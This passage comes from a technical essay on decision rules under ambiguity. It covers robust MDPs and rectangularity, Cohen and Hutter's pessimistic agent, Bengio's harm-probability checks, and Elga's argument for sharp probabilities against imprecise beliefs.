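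With a rectangular set, *p* could be 1 in the north and 0 in the south. The agent then plans to play safe in the south and does so, but it gives up a guaranteed 1/4 by ignoring its knowledge that *p* is the same in both places. An infra-Bayesian agent could keep that knowledge by storing the north's contribution, ½(1 − *p*), as an offset, and it would go on gambling half the time.

No choice of set avoids this problem in general. Grand-Clément proves that, for closed convex sets of transition probabilities, the usual backward recursion gives the correct value for every choice of rewards, starting probabilities and discount rate only if the set is rectangular. Rectangular sets are also the only ones that guarantee a single policy that is best from every starting point, including random ones. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026)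 adds that this holds when nothing restricts the rewards. For particular rewards, other sets can work.

An agent with a convex rectangular set has no need to update its beliefs either, since some policy that looks only at the current state is always optimal. The agent therefore has nothing to gain from experience. Suppose one of two buttons always leads to a reward of 1 and the other never does, and the agent gets to press a button every other step. If it knows this, it can press one at random and use the result to choose correctly from then on. With rewards losing 10% of their value per step, this guarantees about 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy without memory. But the convex version of this set also includes the possibility that both buttons work half the time. In that case there is nothing to learn, so the best guarantee falls to 2.37.

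### Uncertainty that links the states

Researchers have therefore looked for non-rectangular sets that are still manageable. One kind limits the model's total error across all states, so a large error in one state leaves less room for errors in others. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes such sets as narrower and less conservative than rectangular ones, and relates the difficulty of finding the worst case to how far the set is from its rectangular approximation.

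That difficulty can be severe, since even calculating the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard for a general convex set. In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found a class of sets without this problem, in which a standard measure of distance limits the total error. They split each set into infinitely many rectangular ones, which gave them the first algorithms for evaluating a policy against non-rectangular uncertainty. These algorithms did much better than brute force in their experiments.

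This progress concerns the value of a policy judged from the start. An agent can still want a different policy later, as the coin example shows, so it needs some way to commit itself.

Some alternatives to rectangularity also differ from it less than they seem to. In one popular model, a few unknown factors determine all the transition probabilities, so the states are linked. Grand-Clément shows that if rewards don't depend on the next state, every memoryless policy has the same worst-case value under this model as under the larger rectangular set, so linking the states doesn't make the agent any less pessimistic about these policies.

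A model called "lightning does not strike twice" does better by limiting the adversary to at most *k* departures from the reference model's transition probabilities. The agent sees how many departures have already happened, and by treating that number as part of the current state, it can work backwards again. Its choices depend on the past only through the number of departures still allowed, so it satisfies consequentialism as well as dynamic consistency. However, the agent must be able to tell when a departure has occurred. Normally it would see only the resulting state, which could also have occurred under the reference model.

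### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

Robust MDPs usually take the set of probabilities as given. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent, from 2020, builds its set from a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses after seeing the data. It adds hypotheses to the set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the maxmin rule over these hypotheses, and it can hand decisions to a human mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved that, if the truth is among its hypotheses and β is high enough, the agent is very unlikely to cause certain kinds of unprecedented event. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor.

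The agent's set of hypotheses changes as evidence arrives, and this can reverse a plan. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses about the 120-ball urn, that it holds 30 red balls or 50. If β is at least 50%, the agent starts by keeping both hypotheses, so it plans to bet on black if yellow pays nothing and on red if yellow pays $10. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the probability of 50 red balls rises to 9/16, or about 56%.

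| β | Hypotheses kept after "not yellow" | Bet after "not yellow" | Version in which the agent abandons its plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 and 50 red balls | Black | Yellow pays $10 |
| 55% | 50 red balls | Red | Yellow pays $0 |

The agent behaves like a full Bayesian updater when the threshold is high and like a maximum-likelihood updater when the threshold is low. In both cases it satisfies consequentialism but not dynamic consistency.

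The threshold can cause reversals of its own. Suppose the agent gives 96% to the hypothesis that a button is safe and 4% to the hypothesis that it is dangerous. Pressing it earns 1 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous. A warning light always comes on if the button is dangerous, and comes on 10% of the time if it is safe. With β at 95%, the agent at first keeps only the safe hypothesis, so it plans to press the button whether or not the light comes on. If the light comes on, the probability of danger rises to 29%, so the agent now keeps both hypotheses and refuses to press.

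This change of mind is sensible, and the mistake was in the original plan. A Bayesian using both hypotheses would have planned from the start not to press if the light came on. The pessimistic agent ignored one hypothesis because it was too improbable to matter at the time, although the agent could have known that it might matter later. As a result, the agent might have paid in advance for a button that it would not press after a warning. A designer could prevent this waste by having the agent plan with every hypothesis that might become plausible, but the agent would then be more cautious and need more computation.

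### Limits on the probability of harm

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed using the posterior as a safety check. The talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* gives the example of a robot that faces two doors and has two equally likely theories about them. Under one theory, going left kills people and going right gets the robot cake. Under the other, going left gets it cake and going right does nothing. If the robot picks one theory at random and acts on it, it has a 25% chance of killing people, but if it takes both theories into account, it goes right.

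In the simplest version of the proposal, a system calculates the probability that an action will cause harm, averaged over all the theories, and refuses the action if the result is above a threshold. This uses a single probability distribution and Bayes' rule, so it involves no ambiguity. The talk discusses only single actions, but a two-step case shows that a threshold can still make plans inconsistent.

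Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of harm. A plan calls for a risky repair if a certain fault occurs, which happens 10% of the time, and the repair then has a 5% chance of causing harm. The plan as a whole has a 0.5% chance of harm, so it passes. If the fault occurs, the chance of harm rises to 5%, so the system refuses to do the repair. A system with a fixed limit on probability can therefore reject a step of a plan it approved. Expected utility maximisers avoid this because they weigh harm against benefit in the same way before and after learning that the fault has occurred.

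Checking each action separately removes the conflict if the system takes its future checks into account when it plans. But the limit then does little to constrain total risk. A hundred actions that each carry an independent 0.9% chance of harm would all pass, although together they have about a 60% chance of causing harm at least once.

In 2024 Bengio, Cohen and others proposed a more cautious check, which uses a hypothesis that is both plausible and pessimistic to put an upper bound on the risk. This brings back a worst case over hypotheses. The bound can rise suddenly when a dangerous hypothesis becomes plausible, as it did when the warning light came on, so a plan that passed the check can fail it later. That seems acceptable in a safety check, which is meant to stop dangerous actions, but the same method would be worse for an agent making its own long-term plans.

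All these methods also require the right theory to be on the list. As the talk explains, the number of theories that fit the data can grow exponentially, and standard sampling methods may take far too long to move from one group of plausible theories to another. Bengio's group trains neural networks to estimate where the missing theories are. If the networks miss the theory that predicts people will die, the calculated risk will be too low.

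### Imprecise beliefs without the worst case

An agent can have a set of probabilities without using a worst-case rule. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued against precise Bayesianism, the view that a rational person's beliefs always form a single probability distribution. One of his examples is the probability that, in a thousand years, a superintelligence from Earth will have values close to those of people alive today. Someone forced to name a number could do so, but DiGiovanni denies that this best guess has to be what they believe. In his view, setting betting odds is a decision based on beliefs, so being able to bet doesn't show that the beliefs were precise.

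A critic replied that Bayesians have always used priors to represent ignorance. If you don't know a coin's bias, you can spread your probability over the possible biases without using a set of distributions. This is right about the coin, but you still have to choose a prior. The choice hardly matters after a few hundred tosses, but for a question about the next thousand years, no such data will arrive in time, and the prior you choose may determine the answer.

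DiGiovanni also has a different reason for imprecision, which is that the evidence on some questions is too hard to weigh. The infra-Bayesian reason, that the world is more complex than any agent, doesn't determine which questions those are. He also doesn't suggest assuming the worst. A natural rule for such beliefs, called maximality, turns Bewley's unanimity rule into a rule for choosing by permitting any option unless some other available option has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

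For the 120-ball urn, maximality permits both bets in each of Ellsberg's pairs, so it allows the typical choices without requiring them. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, maximality still permits betting on either black or red, so the agent never has to abandon its plan.

This holds generally if the agent uses full Bayesian updating and every distribution gives the news a positive probability:

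1. Suppose two plans differ only in what they do after the news. Under any one distribution, whichever plan is better after the news was also better beforehand.
2. So if another continuation is better under every distribution after the news, switching to it would also have improved the original plan under every distribution.
3. Maximality would then never have permitted the original plan.

Unanimous preferences therefore satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. They avoid the economists' trade-off because they never rank one bet above another merely because its odds are known. But they leave many options unranked, which causes problems. With the urn, for example, maximality permits each of the two swaps that made the maxmin agent poorer for certain.

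### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, turns this weakness into an argument that rational agents must have precise probabilities. The argument requires no new information. In the example, you care only about money, and your probability of rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone tells you in advance that you will be offered two bets, one right after the other.

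| Bet | Rain | No rain | Better than nothing if the probability of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$10 | +$15 | Below 60% |
| B | +$15 | −$10 | Above 40% |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | Anything |

Under maximality you may reject A and then B, even though this means giving up a guaranteed $5. Elga thinks it obvious that no perfectly rational person would do this. So8res's Sir Percy turned down a similar bet, but he could say he didn't know the other one was coming.

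Elga then considers how someone with imprecise beliefs could avoid the loss. One way is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 45%. You would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. But if the evidence can't justify a precise probability, it is hard to see how it could justify a precise price.

Another suggestion is that rejecting A narrows your range to between 60% and 80%, so you will accept B. But by that rule, choosing a raincoat over a suede jacket could make you confident of rain, even though your choice of clothes tells you nothing about the weather.

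You could also plan to accept B if you reject A. Elga objects by imagining one person, Sally, in two situations. In one she has just rejected A, and in the other B is the only bet she ever gets. Her beliefs about rain and the consequences of accepting or rejecting B are the same in both, and she cares about nothing else. So, Elga argues, rationality can't require her to accept B in the first situation while leaving her free to refuse it in the second. Elga rejects rules that judge whole sequences of choices for the same reason.

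The philosopher Isaac Levi had already accepted the conclusion that Elga finds absurd. Levi held that a person with imprecise beliefs need not make every choice fit the same probability distribution. This position is consistent, but it is hard to recommend to someone who ends up $5 worse off because of it.

*Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* replies to Elga's argument and distinguishes two claims in it, that a rational agent never makes the losing pair of choices and that no promising theory of imprecise beliefs can explain why. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that the second claim fails for the maxmin rule, which the original paper had listed among the rules that allow the loss.

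A maxmin agent that looks ahead accepts both bets. It predicts that if it rejects A, it will also reject B, because B alone loses $7.50 on average in the worst case, and it will end up with nothing. If it accepts A, it will also accept B, because A alone loses $5 on average in the worst case, while the two together earn $5 for certain. Elga notes that the same agent will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, as the sophisticated planner did with the urn.

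Looking ahead isn't enough under maximality, because the agent can't predict whether it will accept B, whatever it does about A. It has to choose a whole plan. Accepting both bets beats rejecting both under every distribution, so maximality rules out rejecting both and permits the other three plans. The agent then only needs to break ties by taking the planned option from those that maximality permits at each choice.

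This demands less than resolute choice, because the agent never has to act against its current preferences. Elga would still object that the agent loses nothing it cares about by breaking a plan. But that objection assumes consequentialism, which a defender of the tie-breaking rule must already reject, since the rule makes the response to B depend on what happened to A. A designer can build the rule into an artificial agent.

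An agent that follows a plan can avoid Elga's certain loss, but the plan may not be cautious. In the bandit with a possible trap, the arm with the higher reward is the better choice if the world is safe, so maximality permits an agent that assigns no weights to "safe" and "risky" to pull it every time, despite the risk of losing 1,000.
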